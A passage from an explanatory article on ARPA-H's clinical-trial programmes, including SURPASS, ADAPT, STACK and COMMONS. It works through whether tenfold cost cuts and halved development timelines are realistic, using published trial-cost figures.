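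Faster data are less useful in a large trial that compares a drug with placebo. Side-effect rates for all patients together can warn of danger, but they don't show whether the drug works. Results for each group would show that, but each report would be another early look at the results and would need a statistical correction planned in advance. If doctors or patients learned the results, they might also change their behaviour and bias the comparison.

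HHS published a page of favourable reactions to the announcement. Some reactions were more restrained. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI called it "a logical next step" and not a major change, and Sam Fazeli of Bloomberg Intelligence expected it to cost drug companies "a little less". Both expectations were more cautious than ARPA-H's for SURPASS.

### ARPA-H's other programmes

HHS listed three more ARPA-H programmes next to CATALYST in its June roadmap. THRIVE, one of the three, supports precision genetic medicines for hereditary rare diseases, and its teams will explore master protocols that cover several related treatments. ARPA-H's *Treating Hereditary Rare Diseases With In Vivo Precision Genetic Medicines (THRIVE)* set a deadline of 31 October 2025 for applicants' first summaries, so the programme predates TrialBlazer.

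ENGINE and UNICORN deal with cell and gene therapies, which are hard to make consistently. Researchers in these programmes are developing AI tools to reduce failed batches and to predict how patients will do years after treatment. Fewer failed batches would help companies whether or not trials change. Researchers will have to wait years to see whether the long-term predictions were right.

A separate programme, ADAPT, is the closest thing ARPA-H has to a working example of SURPASS. ARPA-H has opened the first of three ADAPT cancer trials, in which doctors adjust each patient's treatment as the tumour changes. One of the three, a $28 million trial for 500 people with metastatic breast cancer, moves from a learning stage to a confirmatory one without pausing enrolment. These are the agency's first trials of treatments in patients, so it has little experience of running the kind of research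 it wants to redesign.

### More trial sites and shared data

ARPA-H announced three smaller projects alongside SURPASS. The company Evidence Health leads two of them, STACK and COMMONS, with the University of Texas at Austin's Dell Medical School as the main academic partner, according to UT News' *UT Takes Leading Role in National Effort To Modernize Clinical Trials* (2026). The third is meant to help patients with complex cancers use their own medical data and navigate the care system.

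STACK aims to open more trial sites. Owens reports that AI will help speed up site activation and prepare hospitals that have never run a trial. The project also includes reusable agreements, and community health workers who help patients with problems such as transport. Aldridge (2026), in *RFK Jr. announces partnership with Dell Medical School to boost clinical trials*, reports that the school will work to make research sites easier for people to reach from home.

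The reusable agreements address hospital contracts, which HHS offered little to speed up in its June roadmap. If STACK closed the 69-day gap between new and familiar sites in the Tufts survey, a company could add new hospitals without the usual delay. But the developers will test it with existing or synthetic records and simulated trial work, which can't show whether a real hospital's lawyers will sign sooner.

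COMMONS is a national collection of research data, with Dell Medical School as its first contributor. It will convert records from different sources to one format and enforce patients' and hospitals' permissions each time someone uses the data. The team plans to test whether analyses of the data reproduce established findings and whether they reliably identify patients who may qualify for trials. The first test matters most for SURPASS, because old records should not replace a placebo group if they can't reproduce a known result.

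### A tenth of the cost in half the time

Fedyukina told Owens that the savings were hard to quantify, but she saw "no reason" why the programme could not aim to cut the cost of a drug's clinical development tenfold. She also thought it could cut the timeline "in half or more". These are targets for a research programme, not forecasts, but it is possible to check what they would require.

HHS puts the cost of developing a drug at around $2 billion and says that more than 90% of candidates fail. The best-known breakdown comes from Joseph DiMasi of the Tufts centre and colleagues, who collected confidential data from ten companies. They estimated in 2016 that companies spent $965 million on clinical trials for each drug that won approval, in 2013 dollars and without the cost of capital. Trials of a single drug that completed all three phases accounted for $339 million of that, and the other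 $626 million was spent on drugs that failed. The $339 million consisted of about $25 million for Phase 1, $59 million for Phase 2 and $255 million for Phase 3.

| Change | Trial spending per approved drug | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | $965 million | – |
| Models remove half of the failures before Phase 1 | $652 million | 1.5-fold |
| Every trial costs half as much | $483 million | 2-fold |
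| Both of these | $326 million | 3-fold |
| No drug ever fails | $339 million | 2.8-fold |
| No drug fails and every trial costs 72% less | $95 million | 10-fold |

Even a model that predicted every failure would cut the cost less than threefold. To reach a tenfold cut, SURPASS would also have to make the remaining trials much cheaper, and seamless designs don't reduce the number of patients enough to do that alone. The threefold cut in the table would be remarkable and already assumes great success. By comparison, HHS expects simpler protocols and fewer amendments to reduce a drug's total cost by at most 22%.

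Halving the time is more realistic, at least for part of the process. Suppose the lung company can enrol 20 patients a month, chooses its dose on three-month results, and needs nine months between Phase 2 and Phase 3, and that every patient in the final test must complete a year. The seamless trial includes the extra patients needed to meet the stricter threshold.

| Design | 20 patients a month | 40 patients a month |
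|---|---|---|
| Separate Phase 2 and Phase 3 | 54 months | 39 months |
| Seamless trial | 43 months | 29 months |

The seamless design saves 11 months at the slower enrollment rate. Enrolling patients twice as fast saves 15 months without changing the design, and doing both cuts the time by nearly half. More trial sites could therefore help the lung company at least as much as a trial without phases, although STACK is only a companion project. Every case still includes the final year of follow-up, unless FDA accepts an earlier measure of whether the tablet works.
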